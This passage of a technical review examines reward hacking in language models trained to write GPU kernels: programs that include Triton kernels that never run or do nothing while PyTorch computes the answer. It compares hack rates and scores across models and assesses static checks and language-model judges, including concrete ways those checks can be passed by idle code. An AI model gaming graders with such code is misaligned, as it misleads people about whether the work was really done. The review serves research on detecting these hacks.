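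AutoTriton's results on Level 2 are more informative, because relabelling one fault as another cannot lower the share of valid programs. The figures below show the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten programs met the standard. Compiled and correct programs count only if they are also valid.

| | Valid | Valid and compiled | Valid and correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, original model | 91 | 82 | 19 |
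| Level 1, AutoTriton | 97 | 92 | 57 |
| Level 2, original model | 49 | 12 | 1 |
| Level 2, AutoTriton | 11 | 10 | 1 |

On Level 2, the original model produced a valid attempt at about half the tasks, but these attempts hardly ever worked. AutoTriton made far fewer valid attempts and solved no more tasks with them than the original model did, so training mostly removed valid attempts that failed. On Level 1, where valid attempts had a better chance of working, they became slightly more common, and correct ones became three times as common. This is the pattern to expect from the group of eight.

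The comparison does not prove that the reward was responsible. AutoTriton went through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and there is no figure for the model between the two stages. Fisches and colleagues trained KernelLLM by supervised fine-tuning alone, on roughly 25,000 pairs of PyTorch and Triton programs. Its functionally invalid code increased even though no reward was involved, so reward hacking in the strict sense cannot explain the increase.

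In that case, the more likely cause is the training data. Many of the examples in KernelBook, KernelLLM's dataset, came from `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own compiler. Woo and colleagues reproduce an example in which the library performs a convolution and the Triton kernel only adds the bias. This split makes sense for a compiler because the library's convolution is fast. A model that imitates thousands of such programs will learn to split the work the same way, even when the task requires the kernel to perform the convolution. KernelLLM's developers say that its code resembles compiler output and that it "often fails to implement a meaningful kernel."

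The same explanation could partly apply to AutoTriton. Li and colleagues also produced some of their training examples with `torch.compile`, had a language model tidy the code, and kept the programs whose outputs matched the original. That filter would let through programs that delegate the work. Woo and colleagues avoided KernelBook's solutions for this reason and used programs written by larger models instead. In one version of their model, supervised fine-tuning on such programs raised the share of Level 2 tasks with a valid answer from 38% to 88%, and reinforcement learning with their stricter checker added only three percentage points.

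These figures are not counts of dead code either. Woo and colleagues require all the core computation to happen in Triton, so they treat a kernel that adds a bias after a library convolution as invalid, even though it affects the output and KernelBench's rules would allow it. Their checker also relies on a language model's judgement, which Liu and colleagues criticize as imprecise. A more direct test would count uncalled kernels in the same model's output before and after reinforcement learning. Until someone does that for AutoTriton, the best evidence that its reward changed behaviour is the jump from 4 to 25 programs without a kernel, but those programs are plain PyTorch and contain no dead kernels.

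### Introns in genetic programming

Code without effect also builds up in genetic programming, a much older method that evolves programs by selecting the fitter ones, swapping parts between them (crossover) and making random changes (mutation). Researchers call the parts that don't affect a program's behaviour introns, and according to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), early studies found that they made up most of the evolved code. One explanation is that introns protect useful code. If crossover hits an intron, the useful code survives, so programs with more introns tend to have fitter offspring. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces this idea to Andrew Singleton, whom Walter Tackett credited with it, and *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) lists Blickle and Thiele (1994),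 McPhee and Miller (1995) and Nordin and Banzhaf (1995) among those who studied it. Another explanation, summarized in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013), is that many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search will drift towards long programs even if introns protect nothing.

An experiment in *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) supports the protection theory. When each program could mutate only once, programs with long stretches of code that never ran were fitter than shorter ones, because the mutation often landed in the idle code. The advantage disappeared when every instruction had its own chance of mutating. Selection also matters. Tackett found in 1994 that programs did not grow when selection ignored fitness. But no check in these systems counted the introns or required them to be there. The introns helped a program's descendants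 or accumulated by drift. An uncalled kernel immediately raises the score of the program that contains it, and only because a linter checks for it. It can't protect against crossover, because GRPO has none. Without the linter, the kernel loses its value while the library call keeps its own, as the 25 programs without a decorator suggest.

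## Where has it been observed, and how often?

Liu and colleagues report the most direct figure. They found hacks in about 10% of the released AutoTriton model's output on Level 1 of KernelBench, compared with 1.7% for their own model, Dr. Kernel-14B. Woo and colleagues report gaps between lenient and strict scoring of up to 93 percentage points on Level 2, but those gaps include many programs whose kernels do run. All these rates come from GPU kernels and may not carry over to other kinds of code.

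### Programs that launch no kernel

The 10% figure comes from a check that records which Triton kernels start while a program runs, in both PyTorch's training mode and its evaluation mode. The check marks a program as incorrect if "it executes no Triton kernel in either mode". It is not entirely clear from this wording whether a program that launches its kernel in only one mode would be marked incorrect. The layer normalization program from the first section fails on either reading, because neither of its branches launches the kernel.

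The 10% figure is not an exact rate of components without effect, because it includes programs that contain no kernel at all. It also leaves out kernels that start but contribute nothing, such as those that copy a finished result or whose output the program ignores. Li and colleagues found that 6 of the 100 Level 1 programs from AutoTriton's final version lacked the `@triton.jit` decorator. If the same share held in the later test, more than half of the 10% would be plain PyTorch, and only about 4 in 100 programs would contain a kernel that never starts. This estimate is rough, since the two teams may have used different prompts and sampling settings.

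It is also unclear which programs the 10% refers to. Liu and colleagues sampled eight programs per task, or 800 on Level 1. If they counted all of them, about 80 of AutoTriton's programs launched no kernel, compared with about 14 of Dr. Kernel-14B's. If they counted only programs that passed the output test, the numbers are smaller, because most of AutoTriton's programs fail it.

Whether the 10% is a share of all programs or only of passing ones affects how much of the model's apparent success was real. In tests by Woo and colleagues, 35 of 100 single AutoTriton programs were both valid and correct. If the 10% is a share of all programs, another 10 would have passed without launching a kernel, making up 10 of 45 passing programs, or about 22%. If it is a share of passing programs, only about 4 in every 100 programs would have passed this way.

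The 1.7% for Dr. Kernel-14B needs caution for a different reason. The model's training reward included the same check, which encouraged it to launch a kernel whether or not the kernel was useful. On Level 2, the check caught about 20% of its programs at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate fell during training. Before reinforcement learning, the model had only imitated programs by GPT-5, so its kernel reward cannot explain the initial 20%.

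### Strict and lenient scores

Woo and colleagues scored several models with and without their stricter verifier. The strict score counts only correct programs that also pass the validity check from the previous section. The lenient score drops the requirement that the program call its kernel and do the core computation in it. It is unclear from the paper whether a lenient pass still requires the decorator, so some programs counted in the lenient score may be plain PyTorch.

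The figures below are the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten programs passed. TritonRL appears twice because its developers trained one version to imitate programs written by DeepSeek-R1 and another to imitate programs written by GPT-OSS 120B, then applied reinforcement learning to both.

| Model | Level 1, strict | Level 1, lenient | Level 2, strict | Level 2, lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
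| Qwen3-8B, before kernel training | 23 | 25 | 0 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 74 | 14 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81 | 87 | 15 | 81 |
| Claude 3.7 | 63 | 73 | 14 | 65 |
| KernelLLM | 20 | 34 | 0 | 4 |
| AutoTriton | 57 | 87 | 1 | 94 |
| TritonRL (from DeepSeek-R1) | 78 | 81 | 23 | 77 |
| TritonRL (from GPT-OSS 120B) | 76 | 78 | 23 | 30 |

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. AutoTriton has the highest lenient score in the table on Level 2, but it solves 1% of tasks on the strict score.

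Level 1 gives clearer evidence of hacking because each task has only one operation to replace. AutoTriton loses 30 points there under the strict score, compared with 2 for Qwen3-8B, 5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 6 for GPT-OSS 120B. KernelLLM loses 14 points although it was never trained with reinforcement learning, which fits the earlier explanation that it learned to delegate from its training examples.

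Large gaps are normal on Level 2. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, neither of which is a specialist kernel model, each lose more than 60 points. Hacking is a poor explanation for gaps this large, because the prompt and the verifier set different rules for what the task allows.

### Why Level 2 exaggerates the problem

Woo and colleagues gave the models KernelBench's own prompt, which permits partial replacement. Their verifier rejects partial replacement, so a model can follow the prompt exactly and still fail the check.

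The rule is strict enough to reject a program whose own kernel does a substantial part of the work. The program's task was to implement a small network layer that passes messages between the nodes of a graph. It ran two matrix multiplications in a genuine Triton kernel but used PyTorch's `torch.bmm` for a third.

The language model judge must also reject hardcoded constants, kernels that copy their input, and kernels that omit a required step. Two further quality rules require a kernel to address a known performance bottleneck and to make good use of the GPU's parallelism. A correct but badly designed kernel could fail either rule without any attempt to game the score.

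The two teams' results for AutoTriton can be used to test how much of the Level 2 gap comes from unused kernels. Liu and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it launched a Triton kernel, but they let it leave other operations to the library. Under that rule, 30.6% of AutoTriton's Level 2 programs were correct and faster than PyTorch. Woo and colleagues found no valid program that beat PyTorch on any of the 100 tasks, even with ten attempts at each.

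The teams used different GPUs, an H100 and an L40S, and small speedups can be noise. But 9.2% of the programs in the first test ran at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, which is harder to attribute to timing error. These programs must call their kernels, because the launch check had already removed those that didn't. The kernels are also unlikely to only copy data, since an extra copy slows a program down. Most likely, AutoTriton often wrote a working kernel for part of a task and left the rest to PyTorch, and only one team accepted such programs.

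Both versions of TritonRL score 23% on Level 2 under the strict rule, but they score 77% and 30% under the lenient one. This difference existed before reinforcement learning, when both scored 13% under the strict rule and 67% and 25% under the lenient one, so it probably comes from the programs each version was trained to imitate.

GPT-OSS 120B has a gap of 66 points, so its student's narrow gap is surprising. Part of the reason may be that the prompt for the training examples called for replacing as many PyTorch operators as possible. But DeepSeek-R1 received the same prompt, and its student still delegated heavily.

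The gap between AutoTriton's fast_1 of 30.6% and its fast_1.2 of 9.2% also gives a rough idea of how common lazy optimization is. Only 30% of its programs that beat PyTorch reached a 1.2x speedup, compared with 61% for GPT-5 and 53% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gains largely to kernels for trivial operations. The programs that fell short of 1.2x aren't all lazy, though, because a well-designed kernel can also gain less than 20% where PyTorch is already fast.

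### From 10% to 30 points

On Level 1, partial replacement explains less, so AutoTriton's 30-point gap seems to conflict with a hacking rate of 10%. Part of the difference arises because the gap counts tasks, each scored by the best of ten attempts. A task adds to the gap only if at least one of its ten programs passes the output test by invalid means and none is both valid and correct. The gap can therefore be much larger or smaller than the share of invalid programs.

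Let *v* be the chance that a single program is valid and correct, and *h* the chance that it passes the output test but is invalid. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance that a task contributes to the gap is

$$(1-v)^{10} - (1-v-h)^{10}.$$

With *h* fixed at 10%, the result depends heavily on how often the model can solve the task properly:

| Chance of a valid, correct program | Chance that the task adds to the gap |
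| --- | --- |
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 2% |

AutoTriton found no valid solution to 43 of the 100 Level 1 tasks. If it had no real chance on those tasks, and one program in ten passed by invalid means, the expected gap would be 43 × 0.65, or about 28 points, compared with an observed gap of 30. The two figures are therefore compatible, even without adjusting for their different definitions of a hack.

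The close match could still be luck. The calculation uses the same 10% for every task, but a model probably hacks more often on tasks it can't solve. The calculation also assumes that the 10% is a share of all programs and that every hacked program passes the output test.

The next figures are calculated from Woo and colleagues' single-attempt results, which avoid the distortion from repeated attempts. They give the percentage of programs that failed the validity check, whether or not their output was correct.

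| Model | Invalid on Level 1 | Invalid on Level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, before kernel training | 30 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 91 |
| Claude 3.7 | 21 | 84 |
| KernelLLM | 68 | 100 |
| AutoTriton | 35 | 99 |
| TritonRL (from DeepSeek-R1) | 12 | 72 |
| TritonRL (from GPT-OSS 120B) | 31 | 51 |

A best-of-ten score can obscure how often a model generates invalid programs. Almost a third of the individual Level 1 programs from the second version of TritonRL were invalid, but its strict and lenient best-of-ten scores differ by only 2 points because it nearly always found a valid solution to the same task as well.

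For AutoTriton, 35% of single Level 1 programs were judged invalid, while the launch check caught 10%. If the two samples are comparable, about 25% of programs launched a kernel but still failed the validity check. Some of these would have kernels that only copy data or perform a trivial step. Others would be valid programs that the judge misclassified, or programs that also failed the output test and so received no reward.

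### Hacks and unfinished work

Several of the invalid programs that Woo and colleagues reproduce look more like incomplete attempts than concealed shortcuts. One program for average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image with its mean, simply calls PyTorch's version. It would earn a reward if only its output were tested, but a comment in the code states that a custom kernel would be needed and that the program doesn't provide one.

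Another program was supposed to perform group normalization, a relative of layer normalization. Its kernel squares the input, discards the squares and writes the input back unchanged. A comment marks where the actual normalization would go. The squaring is dead code in the strict sense, but the program also returns the wrong numbers, so it would fail an ordinary output test and earn no reward.

A third program is harder to classify. The task is a three-dimensional convolution, and the program's kernel only adds a bias, a learned constant for each output channel. In outline:

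```python
out = self.conv3d(x)                  # PyTorch's convolution
if self.conv3d.bias is not None:      # false by default
    out = triton_add_bias(out, self.conv3d.bias)
return out
```

Woo and colleagues describe the program as using Triton only for a simple addition. But the class omits the bias unless the caller requests it, so the kernel never launches with the default settings. The program would then also fail a launch check, and a small change in the task's settings would move it between trivial use of the kernel and dead code.

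The branch is reasonable code, because a convolution without a bias has no bias to add. But with the default settings, the program would earn credit for a kernel that has no effect.

### Frontier models in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026, with five attempts at each task. They changed the standard evaluation by repeating the output test with inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and by giving the PyTorch reference access to TF32, a GPU mode that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision.

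The results below cover all three levels. Speedup is a geometric mean over the tasks that each model solved, using its fastest correct program.

| Model | Speedup | Tasks solved | fast_1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
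| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Under the standard evaluation, GPT-5.5 had appeared to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. The extra inputs had their largest effect on Level 1, where they reduced its average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then reduced it to 0.90. On Level 2, the faster reference reduced the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs reduced it by another 0.03.

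The TF32 correction matters for idle kernels because it removes another way to make a library call look fast. A program could enable TF32 with one line of Python, call the library's matrix multiplication and record a large speedup over a reference that didn't use TF32, whether or not the program also contained an unused kernel. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many programs did this. They report that at least one model's speedup fell by half or more on 59 of the 250 tasks, but that count mostly reflects how much faster the reference became.

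On 35 of the 250 tasks, 26 of them in Level 1, the extra inputs exposed a failure in at least one of the seven models' programs. Assuming one program per model and task, between 2% and 14% of programs failed, depending on whether one model or all seven failed on each of those tasks. The failures include the GPT-5.5 shortcut for ReLU from the second section, but also ordinary numerical errors, such as a normalization kernel whose variance formula breaks down on larger numbers.

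Neither change would catch an uncalled kernel, since PyTorch's own operator gives the right answer for the extra inputs too.

Another audit has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read 453 programs that had passed all the tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged six, and a manual review cleared two of those as legitimate specializations, leaving four hacks (0.9%).

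The figure depends on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34 programs, mostly over edge cases such as undefined values. Claude alone flagged another eight, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the numerical tolerance. Counting those eight would raise the total to 12, or 2.6%.

One of the four involves the hinge loss, a measure of classification error. Kimi K2.6's kernel multiplied each row of a table by the wrong target value, and averaging over about a billion random entries made the error too small to notice. The kernel ran and did nearly all the computation, so the fault is wrong arithmetic rather than a component that has no effect. It could well have been unintentional.

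The judges had to decide whether each program computes the same function as the reference. A program that calls the library and ignores its own kernel computes that function, so a judge following the instructions would have to call it legitimate. Most such programs would not have reached the audit anyway, because they would rarely be faster than PyTorch.

Liu and colleagues applied a check suited to this question to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. However, they counted hacked programs as incorrect and published only the resulting scores for those models, not the number of hacks. Neither evaluation therefore gives a rate of uncalled kernels for a frontier model.

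The memory measurements by Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the rate is not very high. On Level 1, GPT-5.5's programs used less peak GPU memory than the reference on 82% of tasks, and the other six models' programs did so on 61% to 83%. A program that only called the same operator as the reference would normally use the same amount of memory, so most of these programs must have done something different, though not necessarily the required work. The ReLU shortcut saves memory by returning its input, and a library call that overwrites its input would also save memory.

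## Can it be detected by reading the program?

Static analysis, which means examining a program without running it, can detect some unused kernels. It can usually find a kernel that no other code refers to. It has more trouble with a kernel inside a branch that the program never takes, or one that runs on every call but adds nothing to the answer. The methods range from a text search to tracing how values move through the program, and some kernel projects add a language model that reads the code and gives a verdict.

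### Searching for a kernel and a launch

Take softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Here is one answer to the task, with the kernel's body left out:

```python
@triton.jit
def softmax_kernel(x_ptr, y_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    ...                                   # a working softmax

def triton_softmax(x):
    y = torch.empty_like(x)
    softmax_kernel[(x.shape[0],)](x, y, x.shape[1], BLOCK=1024)
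    return y

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.softmax(x, dim=1)    # PyTorch's operator
```

The helper function `triton_softmax` launches the kernel, but `forward` never calls the helper. A text search for `@triton.jit` accepts the program. A linter can apply a stricter rule by searching for a line that launches a kernel. That rule rejects the layer normalization program from the first section, which contains no launch, but accepts this one because the helper contains a launch.

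A check that searches only the body of `forward` would reject this program, but it would also reject many genuine ones, since programmers often put the launch in a helper.

A checker can also search for the library call that actually computes the result. Woo and colleagues combine their search for kernel calls with a rule that flags reliance on PyTorch modules. *KernelGenBench* (2026) describes a case where such a search worked. The task was to compute the margin ranking loss, which measures how well a model orders pairs of items. The submission defined a Triton kernel but got its result from PyTorch's own operator for that loss, and a scan for the operator's name exposed it.

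But a scan for one operator is easy to avoid. The same loss takes one line of other PyTorch operations:

```python
torch.clamp(-y * (a - b) + margin, min=0).mean()
```

The scan would therefore have to cover every operator that could compute part of the result. On KernelBench, it would then flag programs that legitimately use the library for some operators.

### Following names from the entry class

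Reachability analysis deals with the helper function by checking whether anything connects it to the program's entry point. Tehrani and colleagues, at the company Makora, use a version with four steps:

1. Parse the program into a syntax tree, a structure that records which statements belong to which functions and classes. Find the kernels in it: functions with the `@triton.jit` decorator, or CUDA kernels that the program registers through `load_inline`, a PyTorch function that compiles CUDA code.
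2. Start at the entry class, here `ModelNew`, and collect every name that its code refers to.
3. Whenever one of those names belongs to a function or class at the top level of the file, collect the names in its body too. Repeat until nothing new appears.
4. Accept the program if the collected names include at least one kernel. Otherwise set the reward to zero.

For Triton kernels, the procedure could look like this:

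```python
def has_reachable_kernel(definitions, kernels):
    found, to_do = {"ModelNew"}, ["ModelNew"]
    while to_do:
        body = definitions[to_do.pop()]
        for name in names_in(body):
            if name in definitions and name not in found:
                found.add(name)
                to_do.append(name)
    return len(found & kernels) > 0
```

`definitions` maps each top-level name to its code, and `kernels` is the set of kernel names. The loop always ends because a file has finitely many definitions and each enters the list at most once.

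In the softmax program, the code of `ModelNew` refers to PyTorch and the input `x`, but not to any function defined in the file. The search therefore stops at `ModelNew` without finding a kernel and rejects the program. If `forward` returned `triton_softmax(x)`, the search would find that helper, then `softmax_kernel` inside it, and accept the program.

### Naming a kernel is not launching it

Tehrani and colleagues describe the purpose of this check as ensuring that the code contains a kernel "that is actually launched during evaluation." The algorithm establishes something weaker, which is that a kernel's name occurs somewhere in the code connected to the entry class. A branch that never runs is enough to satisfy it:

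```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x.dim() == 0:                      # false for any table
        return triton_softmax(x)
    return torch.softmax(x, dim=1)
```

The helper's name doesn't have to be part of a call to satisfy the search. The line `assert triton_softmax is not None` would satisfy it without running the helper. So would a mention in an extra method of `ModelNew` that no code uses, because the search starts from the whole class rather than from `forward`.

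*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* describes a narrower check. It starts at `ModelNew.forward` and traces calls through helper functions in the same file, so a bare mention or an unused method should not satisfy it. But it also doesn't run the program, so a call inside a branch that never runs can still pass.

Another weakness is that the check requires only one kernel to be reachable. Suppose a task consists of a matrix multiplication followed by adding a bias, and the program defines a kernel for each. If `forward` uses the library for the multiplication and launches only the bias kernel, the program passes even though its multiplication kernel is never called. Requiring every kernel to be reachable would catch this, but it would also reject programs that merely contain a leftover kernel from an earlier attempt. The grader has to identify which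 kernel does which part of the task, and names don't reliably show that.

The result also depends on how the analyser is implemented. One of the programs in *Kevin*, for instance, defines the same class twice. An analyser that kept the first definition, or merged the two, would find a kernel that the running program cannot reach.

### Programs that choose a function as they run

Reachability analysis can also reject genuine programs. This one has one working helper for 16-bit numbers and another for 32-bit numbers, and it chooses between them by looking up the type of its input:

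```python
KERNELS = {torch.float16: softmax_half,
           torch.float32: softmax_full}

class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return KERNELS[x.dtype](x)
```

Choosing a function at run time in this way is called dynamic dispatch. Starting from `ModelNew`, the search finds the name `KERNELS`, which refers to a dictionary. Makora's algorithm, as Tehrani and colleagues describe it, expands only functions and classes. If implemented exactly as described, it would stop at `KERNELS` and give zero to a program whose kernels do all the computation.

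A developer could fix this by having the search follow top-level variables too. It would then count both helpers as reachable even if every test used 32-bit numbers. No such fix helps with a line like `getattr(ops, "softmax_" + mode)(x)`, which builds the function's name from pieces of text while the program runs. An analyser could assume the line may call any function, which would let uncalled kernels through, or that it calls none, which would reject genuine programs.

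Some projects avoid the problem by restricting how programs can be written. The check in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* blocks programs from using `getattr` to reach PyTorch's functions, since this could hide a library call. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), which covers kernels for Meta's MTIA chips, describes a linter that bans `exec` and `compile`, the built-in functions for running Python code stored as text.

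That linter also uses an allowlist. It permits more than 200 functions from Triton's language module and a separate list from PyTorch, and flags any other function from those modules as a violation. Unlike *Kevin*'s ban on particular words, this also rejects operators that the developers overlooked. But a list based on module names misses tensor method calls such as `x.softmax(dim=1)`, which need a separate rule.

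### Following values instead of names

Now suppose `forward` does call the helper but ignores what it returns:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    y = triton_softmax(x)
    z = torch.softmax(x, dim=1)
    return z
```

Reachability analysis accepts this program, correctly in the sense that the kernel does run. To see that the result goes unused, a checker has to follow values. Compilers do this with liveness analysis. A variable is live at some point in a program if the code may still read its current value later. For each statement *s*,

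$$\text{live}_{\text{before}}(s) = \text{read}(s) \cup \big(\text{live}_{\text{after}}(s) \setminus \text{written}(s)\big),$$

where read(*s*) and written(*s*) are the variables that the statement reads and assigns. The analysis works backwards from the return statement:

| Statement | Live after it | Live before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `return z` | nothing | `z` |
| `z = torch.softmax(x, dim=1)` | `z` | `x` |
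| `y = triton_softmax(x)` | `x` | `x` |

The last statement assigns `y`, but `y` isn't live afterwards, so nothing uses the helper's return value.

Liveness analysis can miss dead code when other dead code reads its result. If the program also contained `w = y + 1`, `y` would be live because that line reads it, even if nothing read `w`. Removing that line and repeating the analysis would reveal that `y` is unused. Backward slicing avoids this repetition by starting from the returned value and collecting only the statements that could have influenced it. The slice for `return z` contains the PyTorch softmax and the input, but neither `y` nor `w`.

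Slicing is harder with GPU code because a Triton kernel doesn't return anything. It writes its result into a tensor that the caller supplies. In `triton_softmax`, the only assignment to `y` is `torch.empty_like(x)`, which reserves memory without filling it. A slicer that follows only assignments would go from `return y` to that line, miss the kernel launch, and wrongly classify the kernel as dead code.

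The cautious fix is to assume that a kernel may change any tensor it receives. But the slicer would then wrongly include the idle kernel, because that kernel receives `x` and might have altered it before PyTorch's softmax read it. To get both programs right, the slicer must analyze the kernel's code and establish that it writes only through `y_ptr`. This is feasible for a short kernel, but harder if the kernel calculates its addresses in a complicated way or if two tensors share memory.

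Even a perfect slicer would accept a kernel that adds zero or copies a finished answer, because the returned value passes through the kernel. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* has a separate rule for such cases. It treats a kernel as a placeholder if the kernel uses no computational function from Triton's language module and only stores values it has loaded, without changing them. The check rejects a program if every kernel it launches is a placeholder.

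This rule catches the copying kernel. As worded, it would miss a kernel that stores `x + 0`, since that value is the result of an addition. But the same check forbids heavy PyTorch operations anywhere in the call chain, so a program with such a kernel would probably still fail for using PyTorch to compute its answer.

The next table shows how four general methods handle the main forms. It assumes an ideal slicer that identifies which tensors each kernel writes but doesn't evaluate conditions.

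| Form | Search for `@triton.jit` | Search for a launch | Reachability | Backward slice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No kernel in the program | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Kernel without a launch | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Launch inside an uncalled helper | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Kernel whose output the program ignores | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
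| Kernel in a branch that never runs | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Kernel that copies or adds zero | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Why no static check can be exact

A more elaborate analyser could recognize some branches that never run. In the attention example from the second section, the program uses its kernel only if `self._ext` is set. If the class sets `self._ext` to `None` and no other code changes it, the analyser can work out that the kernel's branch never runs.

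Chen and colleagues collected 62 patterns for writing code that can never run and found that IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor, recognized only 18. One of their patterns sorts a list and then tests whether its first element is larger than its last. A person can see that this is impossible, but a tool can detect it only if it accounts for the effect of sorting.

Adding rules will catch more patterns, but no set of rules can cover every program. To see why, let `Q` be any program at all:

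```python
def forward(self, x):
    run(Q)                                # may never finish
    return triton_softmax(x)
```

This code launches the kernel only if `Q` finishes. A checker that could always determine whether the launch happens could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and a proof going back to Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no procedure can solve it for all programs.

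Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, meaning every question whose answer is not the same for all programs. We can turn whether a branch ever runs into a non-trivial question by changing the branch to return a value that the program returns nowhere else, then asking whether the program can ever return that value.

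Static checks can still be useful, because the theorem only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A practical checker will therefore wrongly accept some programs or wrongly reject some. Makora's algorithm mostly accepts a program when it can't determine whether the kernel runs, so it lets through programs that launch the kernel only in a branch that never runs. A stricter checker could reject every program in which it can't confirm a launch, but it would also reject some genuine ones.

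A grader can also make programs easier to analyse by restricting what they may contain. The prompt in *DRTriton* already restricts what the entry function may do. If a checker enforced those limits and also banned branches and loops in that function, it could easily determine whether a launch happens. But banning branches would also exclude legitimate programs that choose between kernels based on input size.

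### Language models as judges

A language model can draw on knowledge that a rule-based tool lacks, such as what sorting does or that adding zero changes nothing, so in principle it could catch forms that pass every check in the table.

Woo and colleagues use Qwen3-235B-Instruct as their judge, alongside the linter. They ask the model whether an implementation is "cheating" and give it five rules. No rule mentions a kernel that is never called, though the ban on leaving core computation to PyTorch indirectly covers most programs that contain one. The prompt does mention the types that reachability analysis and slicing accept, including kernels that add zero or multiply by one.

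Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge, with a prompt that lists the known types of hack. Reachability analysis takes less compute, so it runs first, and the judge receives only the programs it accepts. That leaves the judge to catch four of their six types: idle branches, ignored outputs, kernels that change nothing and kernels that copy. It labels unfamiliar hacks `unknown_category`. Training also started from GPT-5, so the judge and the trained model might overlook the same flaws.

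A judge is limited by what it can see and by how carefully it works through the program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives an example from operating-system code, a warning about an operation inside a function of about 400 lines. The operation could run only if a condition about 100 lines earlier was true, which depended on a configuration setting elsewhere. A language model that couldn't see the setting could mistake the branch for a reachable one. A conventional analyser, working on code compiled with the actual settings, showed that the program couldn't reach it. The paper notes that giving the model the configuration could also solve this case, but wouldn't guarantee correct reasoning about reachability in general.

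Kernel programs are usually much shorter, but a flag such as `self._ext` poses the same sort of problem on a small scale.

### What an F1 score of 94% measures

The best published scores for a language-model system on dead code seem to contradict these doubts. Chen and colleagues' system, DCE-LLM, reaches an F1 score of 94.02% on unused code and 96.65% on unreachable code. F1 combines precision, the share of reported cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the system reports:

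$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

DCE-LLM works in two stages. CodeBERT, a small model trained on code, classifies a program as normal, unused or unreachable. To locate the dead code, the system deletes one line at a time and measures how far the predicted probability of dead code falls:

$$a_i = \max\big(f(C) - f(C_{-i}),\, 0\big).$$

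Here *f* is the predicted probability, *C* is the program, and $C_{-i}$ is the program without line *i*. The system marks a line as suspect if removing it makes the program look much healthier. Deleting a condition would change the program's logic, so for lines such as `if` statements the system masks only the condition. A fine-tuned language model with 7 billion parameters then makes the final judgement on the suspect lines and proposes a corrected program.

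DCE-LLM's score of 94% for unused code is hard to interpret because the correct answers came from existing static tools. Chen and colleagues used the checker Vulture for Python and IntelliJ IDEA for Java, and assumed that both were 100% accurate, so the tools themselves would score 100% on this part of the test. The 94% shows that DCE-LLM agreed closely with the tools, but it doesn't show that DCE-LLM found any unused code they miss.

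The score for unreachable code is more informative. Chen and colleagues inserted dead branches into working programs, so they knew which code was unreachable without relying on a tool. They trained the system on 32 of their 62 patterns and tested it on the other 30, which it had not seen. Still, all 62 patterns came from the same collection, and a model that learns to hide kernels from a checker might find quite different ones.

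The language model's contribution is also unclear. The CodeBERT stage alone scored 93.45% on unused code and 96.60% on unreachable code, almost the same as the full system. The fine-tuned language model without CodeBERT found only 51% of the unused code.

General-purpose models did worse still. GPT-4o found 47% of the unused code and 83% of the unreachable code, but only about half of the programs it reported as containing unreachable code actually did. When it was given three worked examples, its recall fell to 28% for unused code and 37% for unreachable code. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do considerably better. Still, its setup is closer to a kernel judge's than DCE-LLM's is, because Woo and colleagues and Tehrani and colleagues prompt a general model without any special training on dead code.

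The test data also differ from kernel programs, as they are Python and Java submissions to programming contests, with no GPU code. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and a kernel with its helper and entry class can easily exceed that. Because of this limit, Chen and colleagues worked on dead lines instead of whole dead methods, but an uncalled kernel is an entire dead function. DCE-LLM did fairly well on 275 files in Go, a language it was not trained on, with F1 scores of about 90% and 91%, but Go is much more similar to Java than Triton is.

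### Are the judges imprecise?

Liu and colleagues call the language-model judge that Woo and colleagues used "imprecise" and argue for checks that run the program. They say this in their review of earlier work and give no measured error rate. Other evidence partly supports their objection, but none of it measures how often a judge misses an uncalled kernel.

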